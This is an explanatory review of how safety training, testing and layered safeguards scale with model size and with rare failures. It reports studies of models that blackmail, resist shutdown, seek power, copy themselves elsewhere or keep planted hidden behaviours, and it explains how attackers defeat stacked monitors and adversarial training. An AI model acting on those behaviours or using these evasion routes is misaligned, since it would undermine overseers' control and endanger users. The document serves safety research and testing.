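The curves have roughly the same shape. One to ten million tokens of documents did little, tens to hundreds of millions did much more, and more than about 300 million brought no clear further benefit. GLM followed the charter at the same rate with 1 billion tokens as with 190 million, and the quarantine documents became less effective. The blackmail rate in Anthropic's experiment was still falling at 350 million tokens, but that was the largest collection Anthropic tried. Nobody has fitted a formula to any of these curves, and most points come from a single training run, so a fitted exponent would be unreliable.

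The value of documents depends heavily on the training data that comes after them. The same 190 million tokens raised GLM's rate of following the charter by 53 percentage points when the later samples were ambiguous, but by only 8 when 2% of those samples were contrary. In Hoffmann's law, the benefit of more text depends only on how much the model has already seen. A scaling law for documents would therefore need to include the later training data, and could not have a single exponent. The models could recite the documents' content, but more documents didn't reliably make them act on it.

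It is unclear how far this applies outside invented worlds. Real training might weaken the documents' effect even more, since Baines and colleagues' general fine-tuning used only a tenth of the tokens in the Olmo 3 recipe and included no reinforcement learning. They also point out that AI companies may have better methods than the published ones. The charter is also an odd test of principles, because a model couldn't work out a limit of exactly three runs a week by thinking about fairness. When it fails to apply that rule, it may have failed to remember a detail rather than to understand a reason.

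Their most realistic experiment used Li and colleagues' documents about shutdown, which do give reasons. When none of the fine-tuning examples went against the specification, the older Qwen model misbehaved in 6% of the staged tests. When 2% of the examples went against it, the rate was 31% with the documents and 65% without them. At 20%, the rate was 67% even with the documents, the same as for a model with neither the documents nor the specification's examples. The newer Qwen model returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the examples went against the specification.

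## Do larger models need more safety data or less?

Larger models have mostly needed fewer safety examples than smaller ones to reach the same target. Training on those examples has often still taken more computation, because a larger model uses more computation per example. Safety monitors also needed fewer labels on larger models. On some tests, however, only large reward models improved with more preference pairs. Among the largest models tested, further increases in size may not reduce the number of safety examples needed.

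### Measuring the burden of a correction

Findings conflict on whether safety gets harder as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews studies in which larger models agreed more readily with users' opinions but were better at judging how likely their own answers were to be right. In another study, size did not affect how well models from 7 to 70 billion parameters resisted attacks. Canale therefore proposes measuring each risk separately.

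The quantity to measure is the alignment burden, which is the amount of a resource, such as examples or computation, that a given training method needs to bring a model from a given starting point to a fixed safety target. For each risk r, Canale models it as a power law:

B_r(N) = a_r × N^α_r

Here N is the number of parameters, a_r is a constant and α_r is the exponent. Developers of larger models usually have larger budgets, so the growth of the burden should be compared with the growth of the budget. Suppose the budget grows in proportion to N and the exponent is 0.5. A model 100 times larger then needs 10 times as much safety work but has 100 times the budget, so safety's share of the budget falls to a tenth of what it was. At an exponent of 1 the share stays the same, and above 1 it grows with model size, which Canale calls alignment debt.

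How fast safety training can grow with model size depends on which resource is limited. If developers follow Hoffmann's advice and increase text in proportion to model size N, pretraining computation grows roughly as N². A developer who uses a fixed share of that computation for safety can keep up if the computation needed for safety training grows more slowly than N². But if people can write or check only a fixed number of examples, the number needed must not grow at all.

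Exponents for computation and for examples are easy to confuse. Training computation is about 6 × N × the number of tokens, so if the average example length stays the same, the exponent for computation is the exponent for examples plus 1. For instance, if a model ten times larger needs 30% as many examples, each example takes ten times as much computation and the total is three times as large. The exponent is then −0.52 for examples and 0.48 for computation.

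### Three corrections from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Canale measured these exponents on seven Qwen2.5 base models, after publishing the planned analysis in advance. The models chose between two lettered answers, and Canale trained them to correct one of three faults:

- False answers, on a test built around common misconceptions. The target was a rate of at most 10%.
- Risky dispositions, such as wanting power or resisting correction. Asked whether it would like to run its own small country, a model was supposed to choose "Not at all" over "Absolutely". The target was at most 5% risky answers.
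- Sycophancy, in which a model adopts the opinion of a user who has just described their own views. Canale trained each model to give the answer it had given without the description. The target was at most 55% agreement, where 50% would be neutral.

The burden was the number of training examples a model saw before it met the target at two consecutive checks without losing more than two points on the MMLU exam. The table uses the fitted exponents to show the effect of making a model ten times larger.

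| Fault | Exponent, computation | Exponent, examples | Examples needed at ten times the size | Computation needed at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −1.05 | 0.09 times | 0.9 times |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | −0.52 | 0.30 times | 3.0 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | −0.11 | 0.78 times | 7.8 times |

The computational burden of correcting false answers and dispositions grew more slowly than model size. The 95% intervals for the exponents were −0.39 to 0.22 for false answers and 0.36 to 0.60 for dispositions. For sycophancy, the interval was 0.52 to 1.27 after widening to allow for several analyses. It includes 1, so the burden may have grown more slowly or more quickly than model size.

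One training run strongly influenced the sycophancy result. The plan included only one run at 72 billion parameters, and it needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. Canale then repeated it twice with different random seeds, and both repeats needed between 128 and 256. Including them lowered the exponent to 0.83, but the interval still extended to 1.15. An exponent fitted to one run per size can therefore depend heavily on luck.

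The result for false answers depends on each model's starting error rate. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest only 12%, so the largest had to improve by just two percentage points to reach the target. Canale also measured how much training it took to halve each model's own starting rate. Using the same simpler counting rule for both measures, the exponent for computation was 0.09 for the original target and 0.57 for halving. With the higher exponent, a model ten times larger would need 37% as many examples, rather than 12%. Much of the apparent saving probably comes from larger models making fewer errors after pretraining, although the last few errors may also be harder to remove. The same check hardly changed the exponent for dispositions, where all the models started between 37% and 48%.

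A fault can also become more common as models get larger without requiring more examples to correct. The rate at which untrained models agreed with the user rose from 61% to 96% across the seven sizes, yet the fitted number of examples needed to correct this fell slightly.

The burden also rose faster among the larger models. When Canale fitted only models with at least 7 billion parameters, the computation exponents were 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for dispositions. Curved fits gave exponents of 1.15 and 0.99 at 72 billion parameters, with wide intervals. An exponent of 1 means that a larger model needs as many examples as a smaller one. So the number of examples needed fell mostly between very small and medium models, and it may have stopped falling by the top of the range.

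The smallest Qwen2.5 model met its target in only one of six runs on false answers and dispositions, because the training damaged its general knowledge. Canale repeated both corrections on five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and got exponents of −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for dispositions. Leaving out the smallest Qwen3 model raised the exponent for dispositions to 0.85, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.20, so the 0.30 depended mainly on a model that was too weak to correct safely.

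These exponents may not apply to the assistants people use. Canale used low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on, here less than 2% of the model's size. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that the choice of fine-tuning method can change the exponent for data. Canale didn't test free-form answers, so the models may have partly learned the two-choice format, and the 2,000 sycophancy questions were variations on just 55. The study covered only a few model sizes, the models also differed in design and pretraining, and none was a frontier assistant. The burden also excludes the work of finding faults and checking corrections, though evaluation alone took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models of 3 billion parameters and up.

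### Adversarial training needs fewer examples but more computation

Some of the best evidence on attacks comes from classifiers such as spam filters. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned Pythia language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers and attacked them with GCG. This method searches for a short string of gibberish that makes a model give the wrong answer. For example, adding the string to the end of a spam email might make the classifier label the email as legitimate.

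They defended the classifiers with adversarial training, which teaches a model the correct labels for examples altered to fool it. In each round, they attacked the current model to create 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some unaltered. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds.

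Increasing model size alone did not reliably make models harder to fool. Without adversarial training, a spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of resistance, but more computation in total.

*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI of earlier experiments with Pythia models of up to about 1 billion parameters, notes that larger models have a big advantage when finding attacks is the bottleneck, for example when people have to write them. If a program can generate attacks with little compute, the extra compute needed to train a larger model may cancel that advantage.

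FAR.AI found no clean formula linking model size to attack success in those experiments, whereas pretraining follows power laws. The attack success rate is an awkward measure because it levels off near 0% and 100%. Canale avoided this problem by reanalysing the later spam data with a fixed target, to find how much computation each model needed before attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time. The sixteen runs covered eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters.

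The computation needed for the defence grew with model size N as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent, while the number of training examples fell as N^−0.42. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much computation and about 38% as many examples. All Pythia models were pretrained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining computation grew in proportion to size. The defence took about 0.3% of that computation for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. On three other classification tasks, the exponents for computation were between 0.35 and 0.49.

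The training schedule may have made these exponents too low. To keep compute similar across models, Howe and colleagues planned 60 rounds for the smallest model and as few as five for the largest, and strengthened the attacks gradually over the whole schedule. Small models therefore spent longer training against weak attacks, which probably increased the amount of training they needed. Canale also fitted the four smallest models separately, which shared a schedule, and got an exponent of 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether the schedule lowered the exponents.

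The type of training example mattered more than model size. When Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers on random strings instead of GCG's optimised strings, no model of any size reached the 10% target against GCG, so there was no exponent to estimate. GCG's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task.

Larger models did generalise better to one new version of the attack. After training on gibberish at the end of a text, they were better than smaller models at resisting gibberish inserted 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted gibberish at the beginning. The evidence on training with random strings is less consistent. In FAR.AI's earlier experiments, this training protected only the larger models against GCG, but Howe and colleagues later found that it helped smaller models more.

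### Why small models can understate the cost

Even a good fit on small models can give a misleading forecast if it combines several risks. Suppose a developer has to correct two faults. In a model with 1 billion parameters, correcting the first takes 95 units of computation and correcting the second takes 5. The computation required grows with model size, with an exponent of 0.5 for the first fault and 1.2 for the second.

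| Parameters | First fault | Second fault | Total | Forecast from the first two totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 95 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 billion | 300 | 80 | 380 | 380 |
| 100 billion | 950 | 1,260 | 2,210 | 1,440 |
| 1 trillion | 3,000 | 19,900 | 22,900 | 5,500 |

A researcher who tests only the two smaller models gets an exponent of 0.58 and concludes that safety will take a shrinking share of the budget. At 1 trillion parameters, the actual cost is more than four times what the researcher forecast. Between the last two rows, the cost grows 10.4-fold while the model grows tenfold, so safety's share has begun to rise. The second fault accounts for only 5% of the cost in the smallest model, but it eventually determines how fast the total cost grows.

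Canale proves that this happens whenever the total is a sum of power laws with positive constants and different exponents. As models grow, the total's exponent rises steadily towards the largest exponent in the sum, so a fit on small models underestimates the total for larger ones. A single risk can behave the same way if it combines several kinds of behaviour. The disposition test, for example, includes separate questions about power, survival, wealth and accepting correction. This could explain why its exponent rose among the larger models, although the rise could have other causes.

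The proof assumes that the amounts of data needed for each correction add up and that each exponent stays fixed, but real corrections can overlap. In Canale's experiments, training against false answers also cut risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training against risky dispositions cut false answers by 14. A developer who had made one correction would therefore already have part of the other. And if some faults disappear in larger models, a fit on small models can instead overestimate the data needed.

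Developers can only account for faults they know about, and safety training often failed to remove a planted hidden behaviour that it did not target.

### Larger models also need less capability data

Larger models also need less data in pretraining to reach a given loss. Hoffmann's pretraining formula implies that a model with 70 billion parameters can reach a loss of 2.1 with about 27% as much text as one with 7 billion, using about 2.7 times as much computation. Canale's figures for risky dispositions were 30% and 3.0 times. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the pretraining figure depends on the target loss. The larger model needs about an eighth as much text for a loss of 2.0, and about two fifths as much for 2.2. But in both pretraining and safety training, a larger model learns more from each example and needs more computation to train on it.

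Fine-tuning for ordinary tasks shows a similar trend. *From Parameters to Data* (2026) tested a method that trains a tenth of a model's attention heads on a tenth of the data. With Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the method fell slightly short of full fine-tuning on dialogue summaries and biomedical instructions. With models of 14 and 32 billion, it beat full fine-tuning on both tasks and on school mathematics. The method limits both the data and the parts of the model it trains, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement with size comes from needing less data.

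### Larger models may lose safety training faster

The burden measures the effort needed to reach a safety target, but not how long the model stays there. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The larger models' safety scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. They found the same pattern when they compared versions of another model pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

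Ji and colleagues compare this to a spring. In their account, later fine-tuning pulls the model back towards what it first learned because pretraining uses so much more data than safety training. Larger models may also learn faster from any examples, including harmful ones, which would fit with their needing fewer examples to become safe.

That evidence comes from only three model sizes, and the second round of training was deliberately harmful. After harmless fine-tuning, the larger of Guan and colleagues' two Qwen models was much less safe than the smaller one under the role-play attack but slightly safer under refusal suppression. If larger models lose their safety training faster, their developers may have to repeat it more often, which would offset some of the reduction in examples.

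## What do these results mean for rare, high-stakes failures?

A low average violation rate is weak evidence about rare, severe failures, because random tests contain few or none of the situations that cause them. Random training data also contains few or none, so adding more of it reduces these failures slowly if a model has to learn each situation separately. A model that learns one general rule covering every situation can handle cases it has never seen, but no experiment has shown that safety training reliably teaches such rules. Developers can also search for rare failures or add more safeguards, but both can miss the same unforeseen situation.

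If one request in ten million puts a model in a situation where a mistake could kill many people, a random sample of 100,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of including such a request. If the model always fails in these situations, its overall violation rate is just 0.00001 percentage points higher than if it never does, but at a billion requests a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

Training for the best average can even mean deliberately leaving out rare situations. Novikov worked out how often to draw each situation in training so that the learner masters as much as possible of what it will meet in use. In one example, four situations make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of use. The best plan never draws the rarest situation if there are only five training examples, and draws it about 14% of the time if there are ten. This plan treats all failures as equally bad. If a failure in the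 rarest situation did 100 times as much harm as a failure in any other, the best plan under the same formula would draw that situation 58% of the time, even with five examples.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and a developer tests it on n independent requests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small, which equals 5% when pn is about 3. So after n requests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n (the "rule of three"). To show a rate below one in a million, the developer needs about three million requests without a failure.

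A model also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. A model with a true failure rate of one in two million would get through three million trials without a failure only 22% of the time, compared with 74% for a model with a rate of one in ten million. If the developer allows one failure, the test needs about 4.7 million trials.

Most safety tests have hundreds or thousands of prompts, too few to distinguish a good model from a much better one. A model that is right 99.9% of the time makes 1,000 mistakes in a million requests, while one that is right 99.999% of the time makes 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models that all scored above 99.9%.

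How rare a failure should be is a public choice as well as a technical one. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares this choice to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which came from decades of expert deliberation. By the rule of three, showing through testing alone that an aircraft meets this limit would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

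The rule of three also assumes that the test resembles real use and that the grader recognises every failure. A thousand rewordings of one request are not a thousand independent trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical guarantees for agents on multi-step tasks, warns that such guarantees depend on assumptions that audits don't test.

Replaying real conversations can make tests more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a system that removes the old model's reply from a past conversation and has a new model write another. The study used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. Its predictions of how often each would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, but the new models seemed unable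 to tell the replays from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of those in conventional tests.

Even so, OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Past conversations may also leave out situations that arise only when people start using a more capable model.

### A long tail of separate cases

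The same arithmetic applies to training data. In the long-tail model of learning, most situations are rare and the learner has to master each one separately, as in Novikov's model. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives the learning curve for this case. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that neural networks learn in a similar way. Knowledge and skills come in separate pieces called quanta, and a network learns each piece after seeing enough examples that use it.

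Number the cases from the most common to the rarest, and suppose that case k makes up this share of all situations:

p_k = C × k^−(1+α)

The constant C makes the shares add up to 1, and α determines how quickly the cases become rarer. A smaller α puts more of the total into rare cases. Word frequencies roughly follow a law of this kind, known as Zipf's law. The learning curve then follows in four steps:

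1. Among n random examples, case k appears about n × p_k times.
2. If the model needs τ examples to learn a case, the rarest case it learns is the one that appears about τ times. Calling its number K and solving n × C × K^−(1+α) = τ gives K = (nC/τ)^(1/(1+α)).
3. The uncovered share is the sum of p_k over all cases after K, which is about (C/α) × K^−α.
4. Replacing K with its value from step 2 shows that the uncovered share falls as n^(−α/(1+α)).

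For α = 1, C is about 0.61 and the exponent is 0.5. If one example is enough to learn a case, 10,000 random examples cover the 78 most common cases and leave 0.78% of situations uncovered. A million examples cover 780 cases and leave 0.078% uncovered. Cutting the uncovered share to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as much data. A case that makes up one in ten million situations would be about the 2,500th most common, and the model would need about ten million examples to cover it. Accounting for randomness in which cases appear changes the uncovered shares slightly but not the exponent.

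| α | Exponent, α/(1+α) | Data needed to cut the uncovered share to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 100,000 times as much |
| 0.39 | 0.28 | 3,700 times as much |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1,000 times as much |
| 1 | 0.50 | 100 times as much |
| 2 | 0.67 | 32 times as much |

The second row has the same exponent as Hoffmann's rounded law for pretraining text. The exponent stays below 1 no matter how large α is. Hutter showed that even when the frequencies fall exponentially from one case to the next, the error falls only about as fast as 1/n. The error falls exponentially only if the number of cases is finite.

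The data also has to be new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeated passes over the same text don't create new rare skills for a model to learn. By the same reasoning, training on the same refusal examples ten times doesn't cover a situation that none of them includes.

The long-tail model has some experimental support. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. But in real language models, predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one, which suggests that predicting each of these tokens draws on several skills.

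The scaling of text prediction also has other explanations. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted the data exponents of small language models without assuming separate skills. It used only how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how much extra context helps to predict the next token.

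The model may suit refusal better than text prediction. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) trained networks on artificial data whose features followed Zipf's law. The error eventually fell with the exponent α/(1+α) when the networks classified examples, but the frequencies of the features didn't change the exponent when the networks predicted the next token. Deciding whether a request is harmful is a kind of classification, though real requests are far messier than this data.

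### One rule for every situation

A model might instead learn one rule, such as never to help anyone commit mass murder, and apply it to every weapon, language and disguise. How often each situation appears in the training data would then hardly matter. If the model learned the rule from 1,000 examples, it would behave safely in all of these situations. In the long-tail model with α = 1, 1,000 examples would leave about 2.5% of situations uncovered, and even 100,000 would leave 0.25%.

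The average learning curve can't show which account is right, because different mechanisms can produce the same curve. A better experiment would divide situations into kinds, leave some kinds out of training, and measure the violation rate on each kind as the training data grows. The rate on the omitted kinds should fall along with the rest if the model is learning one rule, but stay where it started if the model is learning separate cases.

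Researchers could also vary how often each kind appears in training. Under a shared rule, rare and common kinds should have similar violation rates, while the long-tail model predicts that rare kinds have higher rates and improve later. The kinds would have to differ in more than wording, and each would need enough test prompts to measure a low violation rate. The experiment would probably need several training runs per dataset size, because in Hutter's model the random variation between runs grows relative to the error as the error shrinks.

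Existing results are mixed on how well safety training generalises. Claude 4's safety training on chat left gaps when the model used tools, as the long-tail model would predict, but later training on chats about ethical dilemmas improved its behaviour with tools. The most likely explanation is that models learn rules that each cover a group of similar situations. The long-tail model would then apply to groups rather than to individual situations. Models would have fewer things to learn, perhaps far fewer, but rare groups could still be missing from the data.

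### Forecasting the riskiest query

Developers can learn more from a test by measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure than by only counting failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a given bad behaviour. A query with a probability of 0.001 nearly always gets a safe answer, so a test that samples one answer would usually count it as a success.

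"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that, on average, one query in n reaches or exceeds. Then −ln Q(n) falls roughly as a power law in n. To forecast, the paper converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, and extended the line to larger numbers of queries.

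For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, and the law predicts another one-third reduction with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | Base-10 logarithm of the highest probability | Highest probability |
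|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.0 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −4.0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failures. But according to the forecast, a million queries would probably include at least one that produces a harmful answer about once every 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Some misses were much larger, since the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about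 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

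The team also forecast how often models would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy themselves elsewhere when given different system prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points when none of the tested system prompts had made the bad choice more likely than not. Developers most need a forecast in these cases.

Total risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

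The forecasts assume that test queries come from the same source as real ones and that the riskiest test queries resemble the riskiest real ones, but both assumptions can fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

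They show how a rare kind of query can cause this error. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a set of 891 nearly always contained at least one. A line fitted to the 44 scores describes only the ordinary prompts, so it can't predict the jump caused by the strong attacks. The long-tail model has the same weakness, because in both cases the common situations provide no information about the rare ones.

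Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, then trained the model so that the forecast from the test set would match its behavior on the deployment set. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the model far less likely to reveal them. But their training data included the strong attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would help with a kind of attack the developer has never seen.

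### Making rare failures common enough to measure

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can on rare occasions give a dangerous answer to a question it usually answers safely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

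The automatic judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests that produced only safe answers would appear to produce a harmful one at some point. Olmo's lower figure suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Measuring rare failures therefore requires a judge that makes mistakes less often than the model does.

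Sampling 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = P_original(answer) / P_unsafe(answer)

Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers out of 500, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, even though 500 answers sampled from the original model would probably include none that were harmful. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It also showed that innocent rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

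*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) found that, on small models, both importance sampling methods had lower average errors than two methods that extrapolated from fitted distributions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that better estimates for individual queries could also improve forecasts.

Another approach breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those that bring the model closest to the bad behaviour, and generate new prompts near them. They repeat this until some prompts cause the behaviour. If there are four stages and one prompt in ten passes each stage, the overall probability is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate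 how often models gave extremely long or repetitive answers.

These probabilities apply only to the artificial prompts in the experiment, which the method assembles from random numbers and another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use. Importance sampling has a similar limit, because it estimates the risk of a given question but not how often people will ask it.

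### Searching for failures and training on them

A developer who knows about a rare situation doesn't have to wait for it to turn up in random data. People or other models can look for prompts that make the model fail (red-teaming), and the developer can then train on thousands of variants. A situation that makes up one in ten million requests could make up one in a hundred training examples. In the long-tail model, this removes the link between rarity and slow learning. Peng and colleagues' guard model, for instance, needed only one real example of each attack strategy because a language model expanded it into many others.

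The objection is that people find only the kinds of failure they look for. Jones and colleagues note that a search can turn up failures too rare to matter and miss others because it tries the wrong kinds of prompt. Training on the wrong attacks can also leave a model vulnerable. Howe and colleagues' classifiers, for example, could still be fooled by optimised gibberish after training on random strings.

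The number of failures a search finds also doesn't show how many remain. Suppose two red teams each find 50 kinds of failure, and 40 appear on both lists. If the teams searched independently and all kinds were equally easy to find, a standard method from wildlife surveys would estimate the total as 50 × 50 / 40, or about 63. The teams have found 60 between them, so only about three would be missing. But if both teams learned from the same published attacks, their lists would overlap even if hundreds of other kinds existed.

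*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets out a testing procedure that aims to limit the chance of meeting a kind of failure that didn't appear in testing. The procedure uses independent random inputs, so showing that this chance is below one in a million would again take millions of tests. Someone also has to decide when two failures count as the same kind.

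Forecasts can make the search for failures more efficient. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacks and an expensive one that could write fewer. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When one option reached a probability more than 100 times the other's, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

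General principles could help models handle situations that nobody anticipated, but models often failed to apply rules that no example had demonstrated. Developers can test a principle on known situations kept out of training, but not on situations that nobody has imagined. A principle with a faulty exception can also fail in many situations at once. If a model has learned that harmful acts are acceptable when an expert authorises them, anyone who claims to be an expert could exploit this on any subject.

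### Safeguards that fail together

Developers can also put several safeguards in a row, such as refusal training, a monitor that reads the request and another that reads the answer. If each misses 1% of dangerous requests and they fail independently, all three miss only one in a million. This seems to reduce the testing needed. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a miss can show that one safeguard misses less than 1%, so testing the three separately would take about 900 trials, instead of three million for testing them together.

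The calculation is wrong if the safeguards share a weakness. Suppose one dangerous request in 1,000 uses a code that none of them can read. Each safeguard could still miss only 1% overall, but at least one request in 1,000 would get past all three, a thousand times more than the calculated one in a million. Shared weaknesses are plausible because developers may build all three safeguards from the same pretrained model and train them on the same known attacks.

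Checking independence takes far more data than testing each safeguard alone. To show that the second safeguard misses less than 1% of what gets past the first, a developer needs about 300 requests that get past the first, which takes about 30,000 dangerous requests. To show the same for the third, the developer needs 300 requests that get past the first two. Only one in 10,000 does, so this takes three million dangerous requests, as many as testing the whole system directly.

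A targeted search, like Eshra's method of moving towards rare events in stages, could find requests that defeat the first two safeguards much sooner. The result would then depend on whether the search found typical examples. A second safeguard that isn't fully independent of the first is still useful if it makes different mistakes, as Cunningham and colleagues found when they combined a probe with a guard model.

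More safeguards can also cause more false alarms. Cunningham's system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, but that is 5,000 flags in every ten million requests. If only one of the ten million requests is dangerous, at most one of the 5,000 flags is correct. The system can refuse all 5,000 requests with little disruption, but people would struggle to investigate each one.

### When someone is looking for the worst case

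How often a failure occurs in ordinary use matters much less when someone is trying to cause it. If one prompt in ten million makes a model fail, ordinary users will rarely send such a prompt, but an attacker might find one after a few hundred attempts by refining known attacks. Once the attacker publishes it, anyone can copy it, and the failure rate measured earlier no longer reflects the risk.

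Attackers can also simply ask again, and an average violation rate measured with one answer per request would barely register this weakness.

For deliberate misuse, a more useful measure is how much effort an attacker needs to find a failure. Jones and colleagues' forecasts can estimate this if attackers keep drawing prompts from a known source, but not if attackers learn from each answer. Separate safeguards still help because the attacker has to find a prompt that defeats them all. However, multiplying the safeguards' average failure rates misestimates the risk, because the attacker is looking for prompts on which they all fail.

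Detecting failed attempts can help stop an attacker even when a monitor misses most of them. Suppose an attacker succeeds once in 10,000 tries, and each failed try has a 1% chance of getting the account closed. The attacker then has about a 1% chance of succeeding before losing the account. With 100 accounts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 63%, so the protection depends on how easily the attacker can open new accounts.
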